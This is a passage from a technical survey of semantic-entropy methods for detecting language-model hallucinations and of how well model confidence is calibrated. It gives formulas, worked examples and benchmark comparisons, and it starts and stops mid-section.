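4. The program computes discrete semantic entropy over the three answers and the original claim.
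5. The score for the claim is the average over its six questions.

The invented claim "She was born in Leeds in 1931" can be scored with two questions. When asked where she was born, the model answers "Leeds" twice and "York" once. Counting the original claim as a fourth item, three items agree and one differs, so the entropy is 0.56. When asked for the year, the model answers 1931, 1934 and 1929. With the original claim, two items agree and the other two match nothing else, so the entropy is 1.04. The claim's score is the average of the two entropies, 0.80. Four items can only produce entropies of 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 or 1.39, which is one reason to average over several questions.

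For this task, DeBERTa judged entailment better than GPT-3.5 did, but it missed some matches. The researchers therefore treated two items as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule also suits short answers such as "Leeds", which contain less information than the full claim and so can't entail all of it. GPT-4 sometimes replied that the information was unavailable or unknown. If more than half of the answers to a question were like this, the researchers assigned the question the maximum entropy, because three identical refusals would otherwise have counted as agreement.

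To test the procedure, the researchers had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. They checked all 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found 45 to be false. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true and a version of P(True) that used the share of "yes" replies in ten runs. It was also better at choosing which claims to discard, up to the most suspicious 20%. When more claims were discarded, P(True) was slightly better.

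This is a small test, with 45 false claims about 21 people, and errors about the same person are probably related. The procedure also needs 20 model calls per claim, two to write the questions and 18 to answer them, not counting entailment checks. Badly targeted questions were the main source of the procedure's errors.

Including the earlier text in the prompt may cause another problem. If a biography wrongly begins by calling someone a painter, the model may consistently answer later questions about their exhibitions, because it is continuing the same invented story. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, try to avoid this by putting every question to the model in a new session that doesn't include the biography. They sample five long answers, split them into claims and write up to three questions per claim. The model then estimates what share of the new answers contradicts the claim or the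 ones before it. With *X*<sub>q</sub> for that share on question *q*, and *Q*<sub>i</sub> for the questions about claim *i*, the claim's faithfulness is

$$F(c_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Q_i|} \sum_{q \in Q_i} X_q$$

An invented claim can also affect the claims after it, so the method passes on part of its unfaithfulness:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \left(1 - F(c_j)\right) e^{-\lambda (i-j)}$$

If λ halves the influence with every claim, and only the first of three claims is unfaithful, with 1 − *F* = 0.6, the values of *W* are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15. The method then combines *W* with *S*, the share of the sampled texts that entail the claim. The paper gives the uncertainty as the product *S* × *W*, which can't be right as printed, because a claim that none of the texts entail has *S* = 0 and would therefore have an uncertainty of 0. The experiments presumably used a different formula.

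Fan and colleagues tested the method on six models, using biographies from FActScore and texts on other topics from LongFact. The table shows average AUROC for detecting false claims. The average for token entropy excludes GPT-4o, for which token entropy was not available.

| Score for each claim | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy within the claim | 0.638 | 0.543 |
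| Entropy of the short answers, from token probabilities | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Share of sampled texts that entail the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

Token probabilities were more useful when the model answered a short question than when it wrote the claim within a long text. Still, the biggest improvement came from counting how many of the sampled texts support the claim. The questions added only 0.02 to 0.03, and with GPT-4o on biographies, IUQ did no better than an existing method that uses no questions. IUQ also needs about 47% more tokens than that method.

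*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for the simple approach. The study compared several families of methods on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Scoring each claim by how strongly ten sampled texts entail it gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on science and geography. The best question-based scores reached 0.62 to 0.65 and 0.56 to 0.59. For a text with 25 claims, the question-based method needed about 176 extra language model calls, compared with 11 for the simple one.

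They use the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" to explain the poor result. A natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the model can give different answers that are all correct. A question with only one right answer, such as "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", reveals the claim. Splitting a text into very small claims makes this problem worse.

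Bouchard and colleagues used smaller claims than the 2024 procedure and asked one question about each instead of six. They also compared the new answers only with each other, not with the original claim. If a biography gives a wrong birthplace and the model then names the right one every time, their method scores the claim as reliable, while the 2024 procedure would detect the disagreement. These choices seem to matter a lot. When Zhao and colleagues applied discrete semantic entropy to claims generated by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, it reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, ahead of P(True) at 0.72 to 0.79. Their own method, which scores claims by their place in a network of claims and sampled texts, reached 0.81 to 0.86.

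Checking claims against whole sampled texts also has a weakness, because a true but minor fact may appear in only one of them and so get a low score. When Bouchard and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the claims from biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 original claims, the filter removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones.

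## Grouping answers, correcting for few samples and cutting the cost

Calculating semantic entropy requires grouping answers by meaning and estimating how probable each meaning is, including any that don't appear in the ten samples. Both steps can introduce errors. The method also requires generating about ten times as much text as a single answer. Researchers have proposed alternatives for each step, but they often reach different conclusions about which works best.

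### Deciding whether two answers match

A program can group answers with a small entailment model such as DeBERTa, with a prompted language model, or by the distance between embeddings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues compared all three with a person's judgment in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They used GPT-4 Turbo to help write 131 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with the person.

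| Method | Answers with several meanings | Answers that all meant the same |
|---|---|---|
| Small entailment model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, linked within a distance of 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, linked within a distance of 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The small entailment model agreed with the person at least as often as GPT-4o-mini did, and it costs far less to run. GPT-4o-mini scored higher on normalized mutual information (0.72 to 0.64) when the answers had several meanings. Both still make many mistakes. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so an agreement of 0.85 leaves about seven pairs wrong. Kuhn and colleagues' entailment model was right more often, probably because most of their questions had one right answer, which makes answers easier to compare. A stronger language model than GPT-4o-mini might also do better.

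Grouping answers by embedding distance depends heavily on the cutoff. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered the agreement from 0.82 to 0.66, probably because the program began to merge different answers. Embeddings also measure similarity, not equivalence. "Born in 1931" and "born in 1934" are similar, but they can't both be true of one person.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) groups answers without a single fixed cutoff. The method embeds each answer together with the question, tries different numbers of clusters and rejects any grouping that contains a loose cluster. Among the remaining groupings, it favors those with compact clusters that lie far apart. In tests with four models of about 7 billion parameters on five sets of questions, it had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations.

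The gains over ordinary semantic entropy were small. Averaged over the five sets of questions, AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.746 for Falcon 7B Instruct and from 0.815 to 0.818 for Llama 2 7B. Unlike ordinary semantic entropy, the method needs labeled answers to tune two thresholds. The program also considers only groupings with at least two clusters, unless the embeddings are nearly identical, so ten different paraphrases of one answer would get an entropy above zero.

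### When "same" and "different" are too few options

Clustering treats every pair of answers as either the same or different, so it can't represent partial agreement even with a perfect entailment judge. LLaMA 2's answers "1998" and "1 October 1998" are compatible but belong to separate clusters. If ten samples split evenly between them, the semantic entropy is 0.69, the same as if the two dates contradicted each other.

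Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027) give a similar example in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, where "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century" but not the reverse. These one-way implications seem to be common. Across eight models, an entailment model found at least one among the sampled answers for 64% of TriviaQA questions and 93% of SQuAD questions, though it may have misidentified some of them.

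Long answers cause a different failure, because a single extra detail can stop two sentences from entailing each other. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of clusters when Llama 3.1 8B answered SQuAD questions. Some of this correlation could arise because the model writes more when it is unsure. If all ten answers to a question land in separate clusters, discrete semantic entropy is always 2.30, so it can't rank such questions by uncertainty. The problem grows as models write more. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.1 words per answer across five sets of questions, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B.

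For individual claims, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that groups two answers if one entails the other. This rule groups "1998" with both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998". If "1998" comes first, all three answers end up in one cluster, even though the two full dates contradict each other.

### Scoring degrees of similarity

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the clusters with a matrix of similarities between all pairs of answers. They scale the matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1. Its eigenvalues λ then also sum to 1, and the method takes their entropy as if they were probabilities:

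$$KLE(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and their similarity is *s*, from 0 to 1. The matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$K = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \lambda_1 = \frac{1+s}{2} \qquad \lambda_2 = \frac{1-s}{2}$$

If *s* is 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, the same as for two separate clusters. If *s* is 1, the entropy is 0. If "1998" and "1 October 1998" have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33.

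The method gives discrete semantic entropy if the similarity is 1 between answers in the same cluster and 0 between answers in different clusters. Each cluster then has one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals its share of the samples. Weighting the blocks of the matrix by the clusters' probabilities gives ordinary semantic entropy in the same way.

In practice, the similarities come from an entailment model. For each direction between two answers, the method gives 1 point for entailment, 0.5 if neither entailment nor contradiction holds, and 0 for contradiction. A formula called a heat kernel turns the points into similarities, so that two answers also count as similar if both are close to a third. A setting *t* controls how far the similarity spreads. With *t* = 0.3, the suggested default, ten answers that all stand in the same relation to each other would have these scores:

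| Relation between every two answers | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 0 | 0.15 |
| Neither entails nor contradicts the other | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Each contradicts the other | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The main change is in the middle row. A model asked which scientists contributed to probability theory might answer "Kolmogorov" in one sample and "Laplace" in another. Both are right, so the lower score is appropriate. The lower score would be a mistake if the question had only one right answer and the entailment model failed to detect that two answers conflict.

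Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on five sets of questions. The heat kernel version had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 combinations of model and question set, and on Llama 2 70B Chat it averaged 0.79, compared with 0.70. Later results were mixed, so its advantage seems to depend on the models and questions. It was among the best methods in McCabe and colleagues' tests, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it did worse than discrete semantic entropy. In Raveendran and colleagues' tests on Falcon 7B Instruct and Llama 2 7B, semantic entropy did better than it on eight of ten combinations.

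Nguyen and colleagues proposed a simpler score, which they call semantic nearest neighbor entropy. With *n* answers, *f* for the similarity of two answers and τ for a scale setting,

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f(a_i, a_j)/\tau} \qquad SNNE(x) = -\frac{\log S_1 + \dots + \log S_n}{n}$$

An answer with close neighbors has a large *S*<sub>i</sub>, which lowers the score. Replacing the exponential with 1/*n* for two answers in the same cluster and 0 otherwise gives discrete semantic entropy again, because *S*<sub>i</sub> is then the share of samples in the answer's cluster. For ten answers split into clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the score is (6 × 0.51 + 3 × 1.20 + 2.30) / 10, or 0.90, the same value as before.

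This score did better than semantic entropy on question answering, summarization and translation. Surprisingly, it worked best with ROUGE-L, which measures similarity by how many words two answers share in the same order. ROUGE-L gives "It is Paris" and "It is Rome" a similarity of 0.67, the same as "Paris" and "Paris, France". Word overlap may work because a model that is sure of an answer also tends to phrase it similarly each time. But it brings back some of the sensitivity to wording that semantic entropy was meant to remove.

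Zhao and colleagues developed SeSE, which arranges the sampled answers in a hierarchy of groups and subgroups. It chooses the hierarchy with the lowest structural entropy, which measures the uncertainty left after describing the answers' relations as compactly as possible. They prove that semantic entropy is a special case of this score and report better results than earlier methods across 24 combinations of model and dataset.

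Dong and colleagues use the direction of implication between answers, which similarity scores don't capture. They start from ordinary clusters and draw an arrow from each specific answer to any vaguer answer it implies. An answer that no other answer implies is a root. The method adds the probability of each vague answer to every root that implies it, rescales the totals to sum to 1 and computes their entropy. It then multiplies the entropy by 1 plus the share of root pairs that contradict each other.

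Suppose "1 October 1998" has a probability of 0.4, "5 May 1998" has 0.3 and "1998" has 0.3. The semantic entropy is 1.09. The two full dates are the roots. Adding the probability of "1998" to each gives totals of 0.7 and 0.6, which rescale to 0.54 and 0.46. Their entropy is 0.69, and because the two dates contradict each other, the final score is twice that, 1.38. Without the May date there would be only one root, and the score would be 0. If no answer implies or contradicts another, the score equals semantic entropy.

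Adding vague answers to specific ones can hide uncertainty. If a model answers "1998" nine times and "1 October 1998" once, the full date is the only root and the uncertainty score is 0. That is reasonable for someone who wants the year, but only one of the ten samples supports the day. On Falcon 7B Instruct, the method's average AUROC over four sets of questions was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy and 0.75 for Kernel Language Entropy. Kernel Language Entropy therefore achieved most of the improvement over semantic entropy without the logical structure.

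### Estimating what ten samples miss

Even with perfect grouping, an entropy estimate from ten samples is usually too low. Suppose a model has ten equally likely answers, so the true entropy is 2.30. Some answers repeat, so ten samples contain only about 6.5 different answers on average, and the entropy of seven clusters can't exceed 1.95. The missing answers add nothing to the sum, and the observed ones get shares that are too large on average.

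Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed. A standard solution, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of singletons, or species seen only once. Take the earlier example of ten answers about a drug's target, split 6, 3 and 1. Set one answer aside and check whether its meaning appears among the other nine. It does for every answer except the singleton. One answer in ten was therefore new relative to the rest, which suggests that the next sample has about a 10% chance of expressing an unseen meaning. With *f*₁ for the number of singletons,

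$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{1}{10}$$

The Chao–Shen estimator, also from ecology, uses this to correct the entropy. It multiplies every observed share by 0.9 to leave room for unseen meanings. It then divides each meaning's contribution by the chance that a meaning this probable would appear at least once in *n* samples:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\tilde{p}_i \log \tilde{p}_i}{1 - (1 - \tilde{p}_i)^n} \qquad \tilde{p}_i = (1 - \hat{M})\frac{n_i}{n}$$

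| Samples in cluster | Adjusted share | Chance of appearing in ten samples | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.54 | over 0.99 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.369 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.355 |

The correction raises the total from 0.90 to 1.06. The division has the largest effect on the singleton, because a meaning with a probability of 0.09 appears in only 61% of sets of ten samples. When such a meaning does appear, the division increases its term to account for similarly rare meanings that didn't.

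The Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen meanings is zero whenever no meaning appears exactly once, even if ten answers split into five pairs. If all ten answers differ, the estimate is 100% and the formula breaks down. McCabe and colleagues therefore also estimate the number of meanings from the entailment probabilities between answers. They convert the Good–Turing estimate into a number of meanings too, which is 3 / 0.9, or 3.33, in the example. This conversion treats 10% of the probability as 10% of the meanings, which is accurate only if all meanings are about equally likely. They then use the larger of the two numbers, or only the entailment-based one if all ten answers differ.

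The tests of the estimators used five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Semantic entropy computed from 100 samples and their token probabilities stood in for the true value. The table shows the mean squared error of estimates from ten samples, averaged over the models.

| Questions | Uncorrected | Chao–Shen | Combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
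| Questions with many right answers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The combined estimator was the most accurate for every model and set of questions. Large errors remain, partly because an uncorrected score from ten samples can't exceed 2.30, while one from 100 samples can reach 4.61. The correction can also make the entropy far too high. This happened on three questions where Gemma 3 12B gave only two meanings in 100 samples, one of them very rare, and the rare one happened to come up in the first ten.

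A more accurate entropy estimate is only slightly better at detecting errors. McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 methods by AUROC. Their corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, while uncorrected semantic entropy, with or without token probabilities, came between seventh and eleventh. Two methods that estimate only the number of meanings ranked above the corrected entropy. Entropy over strings came third or fourth, well ahead of uncorrected semantic entropy, whereas Farquhar and colleagues found the opposite in 2024.

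*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) instead starts with a guess at the unseen probability, shrinks the observed shares to make room for it and divides it equally among an estimated number of unseen meanings. It then calculates how much probability ten samples from that distribution would be expected to miss, and adjusts the guess until it equals that amount. For the 6, 3 and 1 split with one unseen meaning, the result is about 8%, compared with 10% for Good–Turing.

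In simulations with ten samples and more than ten equally likely labels, the typical error was 1.39 without correction, 0.73 with Chao–Shen and 0.49 with the new method. When used to detect language models' errors, however, the new method and four older entropy estimators had average AUROCs within 0.001 of each other, all slightly above that of semantic entropy. AUROC depends only on how the questions rank, and the corrections change that ranking little because they mostly raise scores that were already high.

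If an interface reports token probabilities, a program can directly measure the probability of unseen strings by subtracting the total probability of the distinct sampled strings from 1. The 2024 formula discards this information when it rescales the cluster probabilities. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) reports encouraging results from the probability of unobserved answers alone, but notes that this measure ignores uncertainty among the observed ones. The measure counts unseen phrasings as well as unseen meanings, so it's less useful for long answers, where almost any sample leaves most strings unseen.

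*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) combines the unseen probability with the relations among the observed answers. It uses evidence theory, which can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them, and reports a significant improvement over earlier methods. This approach addresses both few samples and imperfect grouping, whereas the Good–Turing correction takes the clusters as given. If the entailment model wrongly splits a paraphrase from its cluster, the correction treats it as a singleton and overestimates the unseen probability.

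### Searching for different meanings

A program can also search for alternative meanings instead of waiting for them to turn up. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, start with one answer and change a single token. In their example, "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" leaves the meaning intact, while replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes it. For each possible replacement, the program averages three scores:

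- how much the original token matters to the meaning, according to an entailment model
- how strongly the replacement would push the meaning toward a contradiction
- how probable the language model considers the replacement at that position

The program makes the replacement with the highest average, discards everything after it and lets the model write a new ending. It then returns to the original answer and tries the next replacement on the list.

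These samples overrepresent unusual meanings, so the program uses importance sampling, which weights each one by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the new sampling method. Under Aichberger and colleagues' assumptions, this ratio is the model's probability for the forced token. In the Paris example, suppose the first answer is "Paris" and the program forces "London" in the second, where "London" has a probability of 0.1. Counting the two answers equally would give an entropy of 0.69. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the shares are 0.91 and 0.09 and the entropy is 0.30, close to the true value of 0.33.

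They tested the method on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. With ten answers per question, it found 74% more meaning clusters on CoQA than ordinary sampling did. The table shows AUROC averaged over four model sizes.

| Questions | Ordinary sampling, 2023 formula | Ordinary sampling, entropy over cluster shares | Searching for different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (full sentences) | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
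| CoQA (short to medium answers) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The search helped mainly with full sentences, and the extra clusters on CoQA didn't improve error detection. The choice of formula mattered more on TruthfulQA, where the 2023 formula did worse than guessing. The OPT models are old, so a current model might behave differently.

The search also used 15% to 33% less computation, because each new answer reuses the text before the replaced token. But the program needs the probability of every possible replacement and must be able to continue from a chosen prefix, so in practice it requires an open model. The weights also rely on simplifying assumptions about which token the program will replace.

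### Predicting the score without sampling

Even a few extra samples per question may cost too much for a service that answers millions of questions. A cheaper approach is to train a small model to predict the semantic entropy that sampling would have produced.

Jannik Kossen, Jiatong Han and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes for this purpose in 2024. To train a probe, a researcher computes semantic entropy from sampled answers to a set of questions and labels the entropy for each question as high or low. A logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the language model's internal activations, or hidden states. The model already computes these activations when it processes a new question, so the probe adds almost no computation. Training does not require knowing which answers are correct. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes carried over to new kinds of questions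 better than probes trained to predict correctness.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, train a small student model that predicts a distribution over the meanings of possible answers before the language model writes its first answer token. The entropy of this distribution is an uncertainty score for the question. The distribution also gives the probability of a particular answer's meaning, which a probe for high or low entropy can't provide. On TriviaQA and the multiple-choice test MMLU, the students predicted hallucinations about as well as sampling did. They could also help flag questions unlike those in the training data and choose among multiple-choice answers.

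Both methods require computation up front. Training on 2,000 questions with ten samples each takes 20,000 generated answers, so the methods save computation over sampling ten answers to every question only after about 2,000 new questions. A new version of the language model will probably need a new probe or student. Both methods can also fail on questions that differ from the training data, whereas sampling measures the model's behavior on the question at hand.

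A predicted score also comes without the alternative answers. With sampling, a doctor checking a drug's target could see that the model named a different protein in four of ten answers, whereas a probe would show only that the uncertainty is high. Neither method fixes the flaws in the score it imitates. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that semantic entropy is zero when every sample has the same wrong meaning. The training data then labels that question as certain.

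The table matches these methods to the access and compute a user has. The choices for full sentences are the least certain, because comparisons of graded methods give conflicting results.

| Access to the model | Length of answers | Budget per question | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | A few words | About ten answers | Small entailment model, with a correction for unseen meanings |
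| Text only | One sentence | About ten answers | Kernel Language Entropy or nearest neighbor entropy |
| Token probabilities | A few words | About ten answers | Semantic entropy, with the unseen probability measured directly |
| Open weights | One sentence | Somewhat less than ten full answers | Search for different meanings, then reweight |
| Open weights | A few words | No extra answers | Probe or student model, tested on new kinds of questions |

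## When probabilities over meanings match accuracy

Even a perfect estimate of semantic entropy describes only how a model spreads its probability over answers, not how often those answers are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two often match in base models. When they match, answers that get 70% of the model's probability are right about 70% of the time. This is surprising because developers train base models only to predict text. The paper also proposes an explanation that predicts when the match should fail.

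### Confidence in a meaning

Their definition starts with a collapsing function *B*, which takes a question and an answer and returns a class. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all go into the class Paris. Classes get their probabilities in the same way as meaning clusters. The largest of these probabilities is the model's semantic confidence, and the class that has it is the model's prediction. A model is semantically calibrated if, for every level of confidence *c*,

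$$P(\text{prediction is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on each of 100 questions and is right on 90 of them. On another 100 questions, it has a confidence of 0.7 but is right on only 60. It is calibrated on the first group and overconfident on the second. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts questions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. In this example, ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.05. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version without sharp boundaries between bins.

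The definition of semantic calibration covers only the top answer, but semantic entropy depends on the probabilities of all the answers, so a semantically calibrated model can still have a misleading entropy. Calibration is also an average over a set of questions. A model could be overconfident about history and underconfident about geography, yet look calibrated on a mixture of the two.

The samples must come from temperature 1, because a lower temperature would inflate the confidence.

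### Why predicting text could produce calibration

Training a base model minimizes its loss, the average surprisal of the text that came next. Suppose the model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss on these questions by multiplying the probability of every string in its top class by 0.6/0.7 and the probability of every other string by 0.4/0.3. The relative probabilities of phrasings within the top class would stay the same.

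When the top answer is right, this adjustment raises the surprisal of the correct text by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. When the top answer is wrong, it lowers the surprisal by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. The average change in loss is

$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 = -0.023$$

A well-trained model shouldn't leave such an easy improvement unused. But a language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start making the adjustment at the first token. For that, it needs the probability *g* that an answer beginning with a given token will end up in the top class. The token's probability should then change by the factor

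$$g \times \frac{0.6}{0.7} + (1-g) \times \frac{0.4}{0.3}$$

The factor is 0.86 for "Paris" if it always leads to the top class, and 1.33 for "London" if it never does. "The" might begin either "The capital is Paris" or "The capital is London". If it leads to Paris 70% of the time, its factor is exactly 1, so the model has to make the adjustment later in the sentence.

The adjustment is therefore easy only if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. It doesn't need to know whether that answer is correct. A model can plausibly predict its answer when asked for the capital of France, but it usually can't predict the result of a long calculation it hasn't yet carried out.

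The steps of this argument have different levels of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss | Proved for any collapsing function |
| Training a base model removes nearly all the gains that are easy to learn | Assumed, with partial support from an earlier theorem about neural networks |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer | Assumed; the proof shows only that a small circuit could compute the adjustment from such predictions |

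The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, so its confidence should match its accuracy only on topics where most of what they write is true.

### Testing the predictions

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training with a different objective, or when a model writes out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought).

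Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The prompts asked for a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, for math only, a chain of thought. Each prompt included five worked examples, and they sampled 50 responses per question.

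Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they gave short or one-sentence answers. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The table shows calibration errors for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct.

| Model and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Base, sentence | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
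| Base, chain of thought | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The calibration errors of about 0.95 look suspicious. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, so the post-trained 8B model must have been wrong on about 95% of the problems while almost always repeating the same answer. The Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning even when told to give only the answer, and the researchers discarded responses that were too long, so the remaining responses may not represent how the model normally answers. The calibration errors of about 0.5 for full sentences are probably better evidence of overconfidence.

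A comparison of three related models isolates the effect of the training objective. The first is the base model Mistral 7B, and the second is a version of it fine-tuned on example conversations with the same kind of loss. The third was trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, which relies on the loss used for text prediction.

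Chain of thought made the base models underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a GSM8K problem reach the answer 72 and the other 20 contain various mistakes. The semantic confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer to such a problem is almost always right. Post-trained models with chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct.

The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small component to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how the model's 50 answers would be distributed. The models whose answers were hard to predict were also the poorly calibrated ones. Most of these cases involved chain of thought, which differs from direct answering in other ways too. The one exception, which is encouraging for the theory but only a single case, was the 0.5B model answering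 in sentences. Its answers were hard to predict and it was poorly calibrated even without chain of thought.

### Mixed evidence on post-training

According to the abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version, instruction tuning "systematically" breaks calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues had earlier attributed this to reinforcement learning. Other 2026 studies find a less regular pattern.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports the claim. When the researchers asked models for their confidence, instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models, whatever the chat format. They also showed models a question with a possible answer, placed in either the model's turn or the user's. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident when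 the answer appeared to be their own. That paper also blames benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

Post-training can also make answers less varied, which raises semantic confidence whether or not the answers are right. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that ten samples formed a single cluster on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3 14B and on 28.5% for the post-trained version.

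*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on identifying what a user wants. Tuning worsened calibration in five pairs but improved it in three. For Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the ECE from 0.173 to 0.066. The base models in the three improved pairs had ECEs of 0.17 to 0.40, far above those in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, probably in part because the task came without worked examples, which left the base models less prepared for the format. The study also used an approximate measure of confidence rather than the share of samples with the same meaning.

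Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has also had different effects in different studies. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that it raised the calibration error of Qwen3 8B from 0.312 to 0.362 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. That test has only 30 problems, so the size of the change is uncertain. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three models this way on factual questions and found almost no change in average ECE. It went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral 7B. All three had already been through instruction tuning, which may have caused most of their calibration error.

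### Good ranking with poor calibration

In Yu and colleagues' results, a poorly calibrated model still ranked its answers well by confidence. Before they trained it, Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.305 on HotpotQA but an AUROC of 0.841. Its confidence was much too high on average, but it was usually higher for questions the model got right than for those it got wrong.

A detector can also be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. The same model was right about 24% of the time, so a detector that gave every answer a confidence of 0.24 would have an ECE near zero. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because every answer would have the same score.

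Whether good ranking is enough or calibration is also needed depends on how the scores will be used. An editor who can check only 20 of 200 answers needs a good ranking. A hospital that accepts answers only when the chance of error is below 5% also needs calibration. With enough labeled examples, a user can map a score of 0.9 to the actual accuracy of answers with that score, but this rescaling can't fix a poor ranking.

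Yu and colleagues measure confidence as *e* raised to the power of minus the semantic entropy, so their calibration errors aren't directly comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. With this measure, a split of 0.7 to 0.3 between two meanings has a confidence of 0.54 instead of 0.7.

### What to sample from a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes a long trace before its answer, so there are two different probabilities to measure. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about an answer given one particular trace. With *r* for a trace and *a* for an answer, the two are related by

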